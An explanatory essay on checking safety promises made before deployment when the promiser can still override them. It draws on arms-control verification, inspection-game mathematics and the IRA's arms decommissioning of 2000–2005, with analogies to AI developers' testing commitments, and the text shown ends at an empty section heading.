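# Checking safety promises made before deployment when the promiser can still override them

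## What it means to check a promise that can still be broken

A party that builds or holds something dangerous often promises to meet certain conditions before putting it into use. AI developers promise to test new models for dangerous capabilities, armed groups in a peace process promise to leave their weapons in storage, and governments promise to keep nuclear material out of bombs. In many of these cases, the party keeps the practical means to go ahead anyway, so outsiders who want to rely on the promise need a way to tell whether it is being kept. Arms-control inspectors have worked on this problem for decades, but it is much newer in AI governance.

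An AI company might promise to test its next model before release to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and to install safeguards if it could. The company's own staff would write the tests, run them and read the results. Its executives would decide whether the safeguards were good enough and when to release the model. Nobody outside the company would have to agree. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, discussed such promises as "if-then commitments". He found that those companies had published by then were often rather vague, short on justification and openly labelled as early or exploratory.

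The deployment decision is the choice of whether and when to put a model to use. This includes a company's internal use as well as public release, and the term also covers a commander's order to take weapons out of storage. Override capacity is the practical ability of the party that made a promise to break it without anyone else's consent. It does not depend on intentions, so executives who fully mean to keep their word have as much of it as executives who do not.

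Formal compliance means doing what the text of a commitment requires, or appearing to. Effective compliance means achieving what the commitment is meant to secure. The two usually go together, but a company can achieve either without the other. Suppose the company promised to test before "release", then lets its engineers use the untested model for three months with access to its internal systems. It has kept the promise as written, because it has released nothing. But if the promise was partly meant to prevent someone from stealing the model, or the model from damaging those systems, the company has been running those risks for three months. Or suppose the promise names a particular set of test questions, and staff discover just before release that the answers had leaked into the model's training data. They discard the set, write a harder one and delay the release until they have the results.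 This breaks the promise as written but better serves its purpose of guarding against the biological weapon.

Arms control has similar distinctions. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London verification centre VERTIC, says any compliance process should separate minor or "technical" breaches from substantial ones, and deliberate breaches from accidental ones. These help with the company that swapped its test questions, but they would not identify the company that missed the purpose of its promise without breaching the terms.

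### Monitoring, verification, enforcement and prevention

People use "verification" loosely for almost anything an outsider might do about a promise. Treaty vocabulary doesn't help much because, as UNIDIR admits, negotiators tend to choose whatever words will attract consensus. Four activities need separate names.

Monitoring is the collection of observations, by instruments or by people. Examples are a camera in a storage hall and a log that records each time someone runs a model. Verification is the judgement, based on those observations, of whether a party is keeping its commitment. An analyst has to compare the camera's footage with what the agreement allows before anyone can make that judgement, and UNIDIR remarks that even the United States, with the most advanced technical means of any country, had trouble using all its data in time. Enforcement penalises the party that breaks the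 agreement, through political pressure, sanctions or, as a last resort, force. Physical prevention makes the forbidden act impossible, or at least hard. Melting down a rifle does this, as would a release system that needed a second key held by someone outside the company.

When a promiser can still override its promise, verification can reveal a breach but cannot stop one. It can also deter breaches, because a party thinking of cheating can never be certain that nobody will notice, or how long it has before somebody does. But deterrence works only on a party that minds the consequences. UNIDIR concedes that a verification system can do little about a party willing to bear them, which is why the handbook states that verification is no substitute for enforcement.

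It also requires detection to come early enough for the other parties to respond. How early depends on the breakout time, which is the time the promiser needs, after deciding to break the commitment, to obtain what the commitment was meant to deny it. If a rebel army can empty its store and arm a battalion in an afternoon, an inspector who visits once a month will report the breach accurately, but only after the battalion is in the field.

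Checks can even make things worse. UNIDIR warns that, in relatively rare cases, a cheating state may use the verification system to claim a "clean bill of health". An AI company could similarly mislead the public, even unintentionally, by advertising that it passed one narrow outside test.

### Five forms of override

The simplest way to keep the power to override a promise is to hold the key. A party puts its weapons in a container and lets inspectors look at them, but can still open the door. The executives who can order a release are in the same position. One remedy is to use two locks and give each side one key. UNIDIR lists a case of such "dual-lock storage" for weapons under the UN force in Krajina, Croatia, in the early 1990s. Two locks prevent either side from quietly opening the container alone, though one side could still break in by force.

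A party that wrote its own commitment can change the text before the deployment decision and then comply with the new text. Some AI developers announce in advance that they will revise their safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and the safeguards that should follow. When Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in early 2024, it called the document exploratory and said it expected the framework to evolve significantly. Karnofsky defends this practice, arguing that mature risk management could take decades to develop, so companies do better to publish a rough first version and improve it. He thinks critics do better to ask how often a company revises and whether it resolves the questions it has left open. This seems right as a defence of revision in general, but outsiders still have to work out whether a given revision came from new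 knowledge or from an inconvenient test result, and they can rarely tell from the new text alone.

A party reinterprets a rule when it keeps the wording but changes the meaning of a term such as "release", "significant" or "adequate". This is hard to establish because honest parties also disagree about what words mean. According to UNIDIR, some non-compliance comes from genuine misunderstanding of a treaty's terms. A party acting in bad faith can always claim that it misunderstood too.

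A party may also keep an undeclared stock, such as a cache of rifles or a version of a model. If the promise concerns a setting, such as the target stored in a missile or the filter on a model's answers, the party can comply and then switch the setting back an hour later. It can do this without moving an object or breaking a lock, so an inspector who arrives afterwards may find no physical evidence of the change.

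### Declarations and seals

Most inspection starts from a declaration, the promiser's own statement of what it holds, has tested or has done. Inspectors can check whether a declaration is correct by comparing it with what they find, but it is harder to show that nothing relevant is missing. This is the completeness problem. If an armed group declares 500 rifles and inspectors count 500, they have confirmed those 500 but do not know whether the group has hidden another 200 under a barn. The inspectors know where the declared rifles are, but any undeclared ones could be anywhere, so the search has no natural boundary.

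The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, limits some of its findings according to how much access its inspectors have. *Nuclear Verification*, a chapter of the agency's annual report, reports that in 2022, 46 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but had not brought into force an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. For those states, the agency drew a conclusion only about declared nuclear material.

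Tagging can help verify treaties that cap the number of weapons. Each permitted weapon carries a unique tag, so finding a single untagged weapon proves a violation, and inspectors can sample at random instead of counting every weapon. But someone still has to find the untagged weapon, and UNIDIR notes that satellites are poor at spotting underground facilities or small activities inside large complexes.

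Seals address a different worry, that someone will disturb a known item between inspections. The IAEA's standard metal seal is a thin wire that an inspector threads through a latch and pinches between two coin-sized disks. The wire "isn't meant to prevent entry", according to an explainer carried by the broadcaster WUSF (2005), and is only sturdy enough to survive an accidental tug. But nobody can replace a broken seal without a new pair of disks, which are very hard to counterfeit. Such a seal is tamper-evident, meaning that it shows interference but doesn't prevent it, whereas a tamper-proof device would resist the interference itself. The literature blurs the two terms. UNIDIR, for example, uses "tamper-proof" for seals whose optical pattern changes or whose adhesive disintegrates when somebody disturbs them, although these seals are tamper-evident. A reader who hears that weapons or reactor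 fuel are under tamper-proof seal may well suppose, wrongly, that nobody can get at them.

An intact seal gives inspectors continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets them rule out changes they did not see. An inspector can seal a cask and return years later to check whether anyone has opened it, according to the IAEA's *Small Device Big Effect*, and the agency verified more than 17,000 such seals in 2021. A broken seal leaves a gap in the record, because it shows that someone could have gone in but not what they might have done there.

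### Why parties keep the means to go back

In civil wars, people often accept a promise that can still be overridden because the parties will sign nothing else. The reason is what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which two sides can see a bargain that both prefer to fighting but fail to reach it because one of them cannot make its promise believable. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, identifies this as one of two rational routes to war between states. The other is private information that each side has reason to misrepresent.

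Barbara Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) applied the idea to civil wars. By her count, 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, compared with only 20 per cent of civil wars. Formal negotiations took place in 17 of her 41 civil wars, and nearly all of those produced at least a draft ceasefire. The difficulty was in carrying out the deal. States that make peace keep their armies, so a state whose enemy cheats is roughly where it was before, but the sides in a civil war have to merge into one country and give up their separate forces. Whoever disarms first can then neither enforce the rest of the deal nor survive an attack. Since both sides know this, neither can trust the other's promise, even when both sincerely want peace.

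Walter argues that disarming in small matched steps does not solve the problem. At some point a side can no longer defend itself alone, and an opponent who means to cheat need only wait until then. The vulnerable side foresees this and stops disarming before it reaches that point. A plan that is 95 per cent safe will not reassure people for whom the remaining 5 per cent is annihilation. New joint institutions are no better at first, because former officials and former rebels staff them and keep their old loyalties.

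Walter's solution is an outside guarantor with its own interest in the peace, enough force to punish either side, and some visible sign of resolve, such as troops already in place. In Angola, the UNITA rebels refused to start demobilising until a UN force of 12,000 had arrived. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether the guarantee has to be forceful. This is a fair question, because UNIDIR lists military observers but no troops for the UN mission that verified the end of El Salvador's war.

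Fearon (2004), in *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, locates the problem in time. A government in a moment of weakness offers a rebellious region autonomy. The rebels expect the government to recover, and nothing will then stop it from taking the autonomy back. In his model, control of the region is worth 1 per period, and both sides discount each later period by a factor δ between 0 and 1, so the region is worth 1/(1 − δ) in all. Let V_G be what a strong government can expect if it seizes full control and fights whenever the rebels rise, and V_R what the rebels can expect if they fight now, while it is weak. Provided that each side would rather fight on than give up, no peaceful equilibrium exists when

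δV_G + V_R > 1/(1 − δ).

The left side adds up what the two parties could get by going back on a deal or refusing one. In an invented example, if δ is 0.9, the region is worth 10. A government that could expect 7 by reneging next period values that at 6.3 today. If the rebels could expect 4 from fighting, the total is 10.3. The region is not worth enough to match what both parties could get, even though peace would leave more to share than war.

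In a footnote, Fearon also asks Walter why a settlement must include thorough disarmament when the rebels could keep their guns and agree not to use them. He grants that many settlements did require disarmament and that it caused major obstacles. But under his alternative, the rebels would make a promise while deliberately keeping the ability to override it. Their guns are insurance against a government that recovers its strength, and are also why the government will want someone to check that the rebels are keeping their promise.

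Walter's argument applies only partly to an AI company, which does not fear massacre if it gives up control over its releases, and Fearon's applies better. A promise to hold back a dangerous model is easy to make a year before the model exists but hard to keep when the model is finished and a rival has just released its own.

When a promiser can still override its promise, whether outsiders can rely on it depends on five things: who can make the deployment decision alone, what the promiser declared and could have left out, what the inspectors saw for themselves, how soon a reversal would be detected compared with the breakout time, and what happens after it is detected. In a treaty between two states, very little may happen. UNIDIR observes that if the two cannot resolve a breach together, the other party can only take measures of its own, up to leaving the treaty.

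## What inspection can achieve when it cannot prevent

Inspectors who cannot stop a party from breaking its promise can still deter it from doing so. They must be likely to detect a breach, and to detect it early enough for others to act. The others must then respond in a way that leaves the party worse off than if it had kept its promise. Deterrence can fail if any one of these three conditions is not met.

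### The chance of seeing a breach

Inspectors rarely have time to examine everything, so they examine a random sample. Suppose a store holds N containers, the party has tampered with r of them, and the inspectors open n. They miss the tampering only if every container they open is an untouched one. Write C(N, n) for the number of ways to choose n containers from N. Of these, C(N−r, n) avoid all the altered ones, so the probability of finding at least one is

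P = 1 − C(N−r, n)/C(N, n).

If five of 100 containers have been altered and inspectors open 20, the chance P of finding at least one altered container is about 68 per cent. It is this high because the cheater escapes detection only if all five are among the 80 left unopened. If the cheater had altered only one container, the same 20 inspections would find it 20 per cent of the time.

Inspectors planning a visit need to work backwards, from the risk they will accept to the number of containers they must open. If β is the accepted chance of missing everything, then

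n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/r)).

With β = 5 per cent, the formula gives about 45 containers for the same store. The IAEA uses this formula to plan its inspections, rounding up, and commonly aims for a 20, 50 or 90 per cent chance of selecting an altered item. In the store of 100, that means opening 5, 13 or 37 containers.

The value of r comes from a judgement about what a cheater would need. For plutonium, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms, roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. If each container held 1.6 kilograms, a state would have to empty five, so r would be 5. Sampling works much less well when one item is enough. An AI developer that wants to run a single undeclared copy of a model might need only one machine, so r would be 1, and inspectors would have to check 95 machines out of 100 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

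After opening an altered container, inspectors also need their instruments to detect the alteration. If the instruments did so only half the time, the 68 per cent in the first example would fall to about 41. A cheater can exploit this by taking a little from many containers instead of emptying a few, which leaves more altered containers to find but makes each alteration harder to detect.

### Whether the breach pays

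Suppose a party gains G from a breach that nobody punishes and loses L from one that somebody does, both compared with keeping the promise. Let p be the probability that inspectors detect the breach, and q the probability that punishment follows detection. The breach then ends in punishment with probability pq, and its expected value to the party is (1 − pq)G − pqL. A party that goes by this figure will have no reason to cheat when it is zero or less, which rearranges to

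pq ≥ G/(G + L).

If G is 1 and L is 4, pq must be at least 20 per cent. If every detected breach is punished, inspectors need to catch only 20 per cent of breaches. If only a quarter of detected breaches are punished, they need to catch 80 per cent, which in the store of 100 containers means opening 28 containers instead of 5. If q is below 20 per cent, even an inspection system that detects every violation cannot deter the breach.

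Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, saw this problem while others were focused on detecting secret nuclear tests. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection may not deter a violator unless it also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He developed the point in *After Detection—What?* (1961), an article in Foreign Affairs. Roberts (2001) quotes the article at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* and complains that people now remember its title as a rhetorical question, although Iklé went through the possible answers.

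Iklé expected little from world opinion, because "memory is so short". He thought economic and political sanctions would restrain cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might drop them to protect other policies it cared about more. He also doubted that sanctions would work without military measures, which he divided into restorative and punitive. Restorative measures return the military balance to what it was before the agreement. Punitive measures go further, for instance through a military build-up that leaves the violator worse off than if it had never cheated.

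The inequality shows why Iklé thought restoration a weak deterrent. If a caught cheater merely returns to its old position, L is close to zero, and pq has to be close to 100 per cent to deter cheating. Iklé described the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punishment raises L, but the punisher has to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. A violator that knows this may reasonably doubt that the punishment will come.

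The size of q in practice is disputed. National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think-tank publication sceptical of arms control, claims that Washington is usually reluctant to act on an opponent's violations because it wants to protect negotiations. This is a partisan generalisation, although Iklé predicted much the same temptation. Roberts is more hopeful. By his count, the United States had joined more than 30 arms-control measures since 1961, many of which had standing bodies to handle complaints. But he also found new reasons for inaction. In a treaty with many members, a violation may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and East Asian states showed little interest in doing the same with Iraq.

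Evidence can also fail to persuade. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts says many allies came to distrust American evidence because the administration failed to win support for the charge. He adds that governments may find it easier to argue about evidence than to join in punishing anyone. In the inequality, p should therefore be the chance of obtaining evidence that the people who must respond will accept, which may be much lower than the chance that an inspector notices something.

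### Detection before breakout

A response can deny the party what it was after only if

detection time + response time < breakout time.

Detection time runs from the start of the breach to its discovery, and response time runs from discovery until someone responds effectively. If their sum exceeds the breakout time, the others can still punish the violator, but it will already have what it wanted and may be harder to punish as a result.

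The IAEA's planning figures show how tight the timing can be. The agency estimates a "conversion time" for each kind of nuclear material, meaning the time a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. Its 2001 glossary also set goals for how quickly inspectors should detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity. The table compares those goals with the conversion times in the 2022 glossary.

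| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside irradiated reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals sensibly get longer as the material gets further from a usable weapon. But none of them is shorter than the longest conversion time in its row, so a state could have its bomb parts ready before inspectors were due to notice anything missing. With plutonium metal, it could finish about three weeks before then. The comparison is a little unfair to the IAEA, because conversion time leaves out transporting the material and assembling the bomb. It also assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and a state that has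 not would take longer. The goals in the table were for states where the agency had not ruled out undeclared activities, and it could apply longer ones elsewhere.

Even so, the goals leave little or no time for a response. Governments have to confirm the finding, agree on what it means and decide what to do, which may take months. This is why negotiations over Iran covered its breakout time as well as access for inspectors. A developer may take only minutes to release a finished AI model, so no outsider could detect the decision and respond before it took effect. Inspectors would have to detect earlier signs, such as a skipped test, or rely entirely on the threat of punishment afterwards.

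More frequent visits shorten detection time, but they help less when the dates are fixed. A party that knows the inspector comes on the first of each month can start breaking its promise on the second and have almost a month before the next visit. If visits are unannounced, the party cannot know how long it has before the next one.

### A party that watches the inspector

*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes mathematical models of this contest between an inspector and a party that may want to break a legal obligation. Each chooses its moves with the other's in mind, and the aim is to find an inspection scheme that leads the party to behave legally. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field from work on arms control in the 1960s to later uses in auditing and environmental monitoring. It treats an inspection as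 an extension of an ordinary statistical test, such as checking a batch of light bulbs for faults. The difference is that an inspector has to expect a violator to cheat where and when the test is weakest.

In an early game by Melvin Dresher, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. von Stengel (2014) generalises it. In a small invented version, the stakes are the same as before, a detected breach is always punished, and the inspector has one visit to use in two weeks. Evidence of a breach lasts only until the end of the week in which it happens, and the party will cheat at most once.

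If the inspector tosses a coin to choose which week to visit, each week has a 50 per cent chance of a visit, well above the 20 per cent needed to deter cheating. But the party can behave in the first week and wait to see whether she comes. If she does, it can cheat safely in the second week. If she does not, it knows she must come in the second week and keeps behaving. The party therefore has a 50 per cent chance of gaining 1, without any risk.

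The inspector can improve on this by usually saving her visit. If she goes in the first week with probability x, a party that cheats that week expects 1 − 5x, while a party that waits expects x. She does best when these are equal, at x = 1/6. The party still expects to gain 1/6, so a single visit cannot deter it however she times it.

The inspector would do better without the quota. If she decides each week separately, with a 20 per cent chance of visiting, the party has nothing to gain from a violation in either week, and she makes only 0.4 visits on average. She must be able to make two visits if both draws call for one, but the party never learns that it has had its last visit. An AI company that agrees to exactly two rounds of outside testing a year will know after the second round that there will be no more testing until January.

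### When inspection exposes the inspected

Governments often refuse inspection, even though more of it can make cheating less attractive. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments refuse because inspectors can also learn about military weaknesses. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. Inspection therefore has to reveal enough to confirm compliance, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to exploit what it has learned.

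Their model has one state that may arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period, the first can pay a cost k for a chance λ of acquiring the new weapons. If the effort fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. Let S be the value the two save by having a deal instead of an arms race or a war, W the advantage to the cheater of being newly armed over being caught and punished, and δ the weight each side puts on the next period compared with this one. An agreement can hold only if

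δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλW − k.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, and the left-hand side is the most the other state can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that the cheater will lose it. In an invented example with δ = 0.9, S = 2, W = 6, k = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, monitoring has to catch about 16 per cent of failed attempts. If each attempt is twice as likely to succeed, that rises to about 43 per cent.

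This gives a minimum level of openness, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The security requirement gives a maximum, above which the watching state would gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. When the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible. But in their model, if openness carries no military risk, some level of monitoring will always support a deal, however tempting it is to cheat.

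The gap depends on what is being limited and what lies near it. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing bomb material with a ban on making it into weapons. Production takes place in a few large plants, which inspectors can visit without seeing much else. Weapons work is small-scale and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would need access to many military bases.

Coe and Vaynman's main historical case is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. By 1996, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to fear that the United States would use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003. The fear was probably real, but it was not Iraq's only reason for secrecy.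 Coe and Vaynman also report that Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme for years after the 1991 war and planned to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. Outsiders could not tell which of these motives explained the obstruction.

They find the same difficulty between the world wars, when Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which each could count through its own spies. The arms races in the three settings they study account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries, but that figure does not show how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

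*Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) still counts proving compliance without inviting espionage as one of the technical challenges of a new agreement. AI companies face a commercial version of this problem, as seen in disputes over what they may redact from an outside assessor's report.

### Where the models fail

All these calculations depend on knowing the payoffs. Coe and Vaynman assume that both states know every cost and benefit in their game, and the deterrence inequality needs values for G and L. Real inspectors have to guess them. The IAEA expects the risk of early detection to deter states but calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". If inspectors assume that the party values the breach at 1 when it actually values it at 4, the required pq is 50 per cent rather than 20, and an inspection scheme that looked generous could be inadequate.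 Leaders who expect to lose power next year may also discount a punishment that would come after they have gone.

The models also need a fixed rule, so that everyone knows what counts as a breach. Roberts points out that treaties on biological weapons allow defensive research and forbid offensive work, and that the line between them is unclear. A party can work close to that line and argue about it afterwards. Calculating p is even harder when the party can rewrite the rule, because conduct that was once a breach may later be permitted.

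Even a clear rule produces mistaken accusations. Coe and Vaynman rule these out by assuming that monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. The IAEA generally sets its statistical tests to give a false alarm about 1 per cent of the time. At that rate, 100 independent tests have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one. Investigating each alarm before acting protects innocent parties but delays the response. Punishing a party immediately after every alarm would also weaken deterrence, because a party that expects to be punished anyway has less reason to comply.

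The most serious failure is an incomplete declaration. N in the sampling formula counts only declared items, so if the party cheats with containers it never declared, the inspectors can open all 100 declared ones and still have no chance of finding the breach. The IAEA faced this problem in the early 1990s, when it learned of nuclear material and activities at undeclared locations in several states whose declared sites it was already inspecting. In 1993 it began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to the additional protocol of 1997.

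## The IRA's inspected arms dumps and later disarmament, 2000–2005

In 2000, two inspectors began checking weapons hidden by the Provisional IRA, the main republican armed group in Northern Ireland, without any public declaration of how many there were. The IRA had fought British rule for almost three decades and had been on ceasefire since July 1997. Under the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, were to share power with parties that want a united Ireland, including Sinn Féin, the IRA's political ally. Unionist leaders would not stay in government with Sinn Féin while the IRA kept weapons it could use again. The IRA would not hand them over because it did not think it had lost the war, and giving them up would look like surrender. In March 1997 it had ruled this out "under any circumstances and to anyone", as The Irish Times recalled in *A major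 departure in thinking for IRA*. It had also stored most of its heavier weapons for what the newspaper called a doomsday scenario. This resembles the fear that Walter says stops the sides in a civil war from disarming.

The new government took office in December 1999 and lasted ten weeks. The IRA had still not begun to disarm by February, so Peter Mandelson, the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland, suspended the government. He told the Commons in May that unionist confidence would otherwise have collapsed (Hansard, 2000).

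### Three visits to the dumps

On 6 May 2000 the IRA (2000) promised to put its arms "completely and verifiably" beyond use, provided the British and Irish governments carried out what they had agreed. It also promised to let outsiders inspect "a number of our arms dumps" within weeks and re-inspect them regularly. The first promise had no date, and the second covered only the dumps the IRA chose to show.

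The two prime ministers named the inspectors the same day in *Joint Statement by Tony Blair and Bertie Ahern* (Blair and Ahern, 2000). They were Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and Cyril Ramaphosa, a former secretary-general of the African National Congress. The inspectors were to look at the contents of the dumps, return to check whether anyone had disturbed them, and report to the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning (IICD). The two governments had set up this three-member body, led by the Canadian general John de Chastelain, in 1997 to oversee disarmament.

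The inspectors first took advice from specialists who had inspected arms elsewhere. They then visited "several" dumps, according to the IICD's *Statement by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2000). In *Report on the First Inspection of IRA Weapons Dumps*, Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa (2000) wrote on 26 June that they had seen a substantial amount of weapons and explosives in safe storage and had "ensured that the weapons and explosives cannot be used without our detection".

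In their next report, *Report on the Second Inspection of IRA Weapons Dumps*, dated 26 October 2000, they said they had returned to the same dumps and found no tampering. They planned a third visit for early 2001, but movement restrictions during an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in livestock delayed it until the spring. On 30 May 2001, in *Report on the Third Inspection of IRA Weapons Dumps*, they again reported that nobody had touched the weapons.

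The inspectors claimed only that they would detect any use of the weapons. The IRA still controlled the dumps and could have emptied one at any time, much as Nepal's Maoists later held the keys to their own weapons containers. The inspectors never explained in public how they would detect use. If they relied on seals or hidden marks, they would have learned of a removal only at their next inspection. According to The Irish Times, the Women's Coalition, a small party that met the inspectors in May 2000, understood that they would report every three months, but the gaps between their reports were four months and then seven.

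Access also depended on the IRA. The inspectors wrote that the second visit took place at their request, but a day earlier the IRA had announced it as a decision of its own leadership. In the same statement, the IRA said it had not resumed discussions with the IICD because Britain had not kept its side of the bargain. If the IRA had also refused a visit, the inspectors could only have reported the refusal. When a Conservative MP asked Mandelson in May what sanctions would follow if the arrangement failed, he replied that he was not planning for failure and that everyone would be able to see who was responsible. His answer was vague, but he had already shown that he would suspend a government in which Sinn Féin held ministries.

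### What the reports left out

The three reports do not give the number of dumps, their locations, the contents of each or the share of the IRA's arsenal they held. In the Irish Echo in June 2000, Cadwallader reported three dumps in the south-west of the island, but The Irish Times' *Arms inspectors resign* later put the number at two.

The value of the inspections depended mostly on how much of the IRA's arsenal was in the inspected dumps. According to The Irish Times, the IRA had smuggled in at least 300 tonnes of weapons from Libya in the 1980s and still had enough firearms for about 600 soldiers. Two or three dumps might have held most of this or only a small part, and the inspections couldn't show which.

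In October 2000, Lord Laird asked in the House of Lords whether the June inspections had produced a detailed list of the weapons and, if not, what the merits of such inspections were. According to Hansard, Lord Falconer, answering for the government, repeated the inspectors' assurance about detection and said it was up to them to decide what information they needed. He did not say whether a list existed. His answer is reasonable on tampering, because inspectors can compare a private list with what they find. But it does not help anyone else judge how much of the threat the inspections covered.

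Even a complete list of the dumps would have revealed little about whether the IRA could resume its campaign. Security sources told The Irish Times that the inspected weapons were not central to that campaign. The Libyan rifles and machine guns suited an open assault on the British army, which the IRA knew it would lose. It had turned instead to hit-and-run attacks and large bombs, which it made from fertiliser and sugar with home-made boosters. The IRA could therefore have resumed bombing quickly, even without the rifles.

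David Trimble, leader of the Ulster Unionists and head of the suspended government, objected only to treating the inspections as enough. "The dumps are not the permanent solution," he said after meeting the inspectors, and he wanted a timetable for putting the weapons beyond use. Mandelson had already agreed in the Commons that inspection was "a start not an end". That was probably the right assessment. The visits showed that for nearly a year the IRA had left alone some weapons it could have moved. They also showed that it would let outsiders into its dumps, which Bird (2000), reporting for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, said it had never done before.

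### From storage to destruction

The IRA began destroying weapons in October 2001. The British law of 1997 defined disarmament as destroying arms or making them permanently inaccessible or unusable. Unlike sealing a dump, this removes the IRA's ability to break its promise using those weapons. The commissioners said in a report, which The Irish Times published in full, that they had watched the IRA put "a quantity of arms" completely beyond use.

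Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa declared their task finished within days. CAIN's archive list at Ulster University, *Reports and Statements by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*, has no report from them after May 2001. The public record of the inspected dumps therefore stops five months before the first destruction. The Irish Times assumed that the dumps the IRA had now closed or destroyed were the inspected ones, but the IICD did not say so.

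A second act followed in April 2002 and a third on 21 October 2003. The third was supposed to help bring back the power-sharing government, which had collapsed again in 2002. The parties had agreed that Gerry Adams, the president of Sinn Féin, would speak first that day and the IRA would endorse his speech. De Chastelain would then report on the weapons, and Trimble would respond by declaring that he wanted the government restored.

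Adams's speech went well, and the IRA put weapons beyond use. In the IICD's *Statement by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2003), de Chastelain described them as "light, medium and heavy" ordnance and the amount as considerably larger than the previous one, but he gave no quantities. In *Statement on decommissioning*, Trimble (2003) accepted that the IRA might have carried out substantial acts, but said unionists had less confidence than an hour earlier, and he put the sequence on hold.

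De Chastelain could not give more detail because the IRA had disarmed on condition of secrecy. His spokesman said the commissioners would resign if forced to disclose the inventory without the IRA's agreement, according to *De Chastelain could resign over confidentiality* (2003) in Republican News, an outlet sympathetic to the IRA. Tony Blair told the Commons that the law allowed a group to disarm confidentially and that his government was not free to release the details.

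The people who had to respond had seen none of the weapons that the commissioners saw. In the deterrence inequality, the chance of producing evidence that those people would accept was close to zero, even though there was no chance that the commissioners would miss the event. The IRA gave up a large quantity of arms and gained no political credit. Something similar can happen to an AI company whose outside assessor publishes a heavily redacted report.

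According to the Peace Accords Matrix, a database at the University of Notre Dame, unionists were distrustful because the IICD could not compel anyone to disarm. This may have contributed, but Trimble complained about transparency, and the commission did have an act of disarmament to report in October 2003.

Yet openness might have prevented the act altogether. De Chastelain later defended the secrecy in the IICD's *Transcript of Press Conference given by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2005). He had told the IRA for years that a commission nobody believed was of little use, but he thought the IRA would not have disarmed at all without confidentiality. In 2003 he had also needed the IRA's trust for later acts of disarmament. Nobody can test whether the secrecy was necessary, although the IRA's later refusal of photographs suggests he was right about how much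 openness it would accept.

### Two clergymen

On 28 July 2005 the IRA ended its armed campaign and ordered its units to dump their arms. In September the commissioners oversaw the destruction of far more material than in the first three acts of disarmament. De Chastelain and his colleague Tauno Nieminen handled every weapon, counting and weighing as they went. The law barred them from recording serial numbers, which might have shown whether rifles from a known shipment were missing.

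This time two outsiders, Harold Good, a former president of the Methodist Church in Ireland, and Alec Reid, a Catholic priest, witnessed the process. Good and Reid (2005), in *Joint Statement by Reverend Harold Good and Father Alec Reid*, said they had watched all of it "minute by minute". They vouched for the commissioners' report and said that the IRA had disarmed, beyond any shadow of doubt.

Good and Reid gave the public two more people to believe, one from each religious community, who had no part in the commission's earlier silence. Nieminen said at the press conference that a sceptic could now rely on the word of the IRA, the commissioners and the witnesses, though some trust would always be necessary. Because Good and Reid watched every minute of the destruction, they could confirm that the commissioners had described it correctly, but they could not know whether other weapons were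 still hidden in Belfast or elsewhere. Their claim about "the arms of the IRA" therefore went further than their evidence.

Ian Paisley, whose Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) had overtaken Trimble's as the largest unionist party, questioned the independence of Good and Reid. They said that someone involved in the work for peace had approached them separately, that consultations had followed, and that the IRA had not appointed them. Paisley (2005), in *Statement by Ian Paisley*, reported that neither the commission nor the government had appointed them, and that they had arrived at the site with the IRA. He suspected that the IRA had picked them. Arriving together is weak evidence of this, since the IRA controlled the sites and had to bring everyone there. But for the same reason, nobody could have become a witness without the IRA's consent. Paisley would have found it harder to dismiss a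 witness chosen by the sceptics.

### Judging whether anything was left

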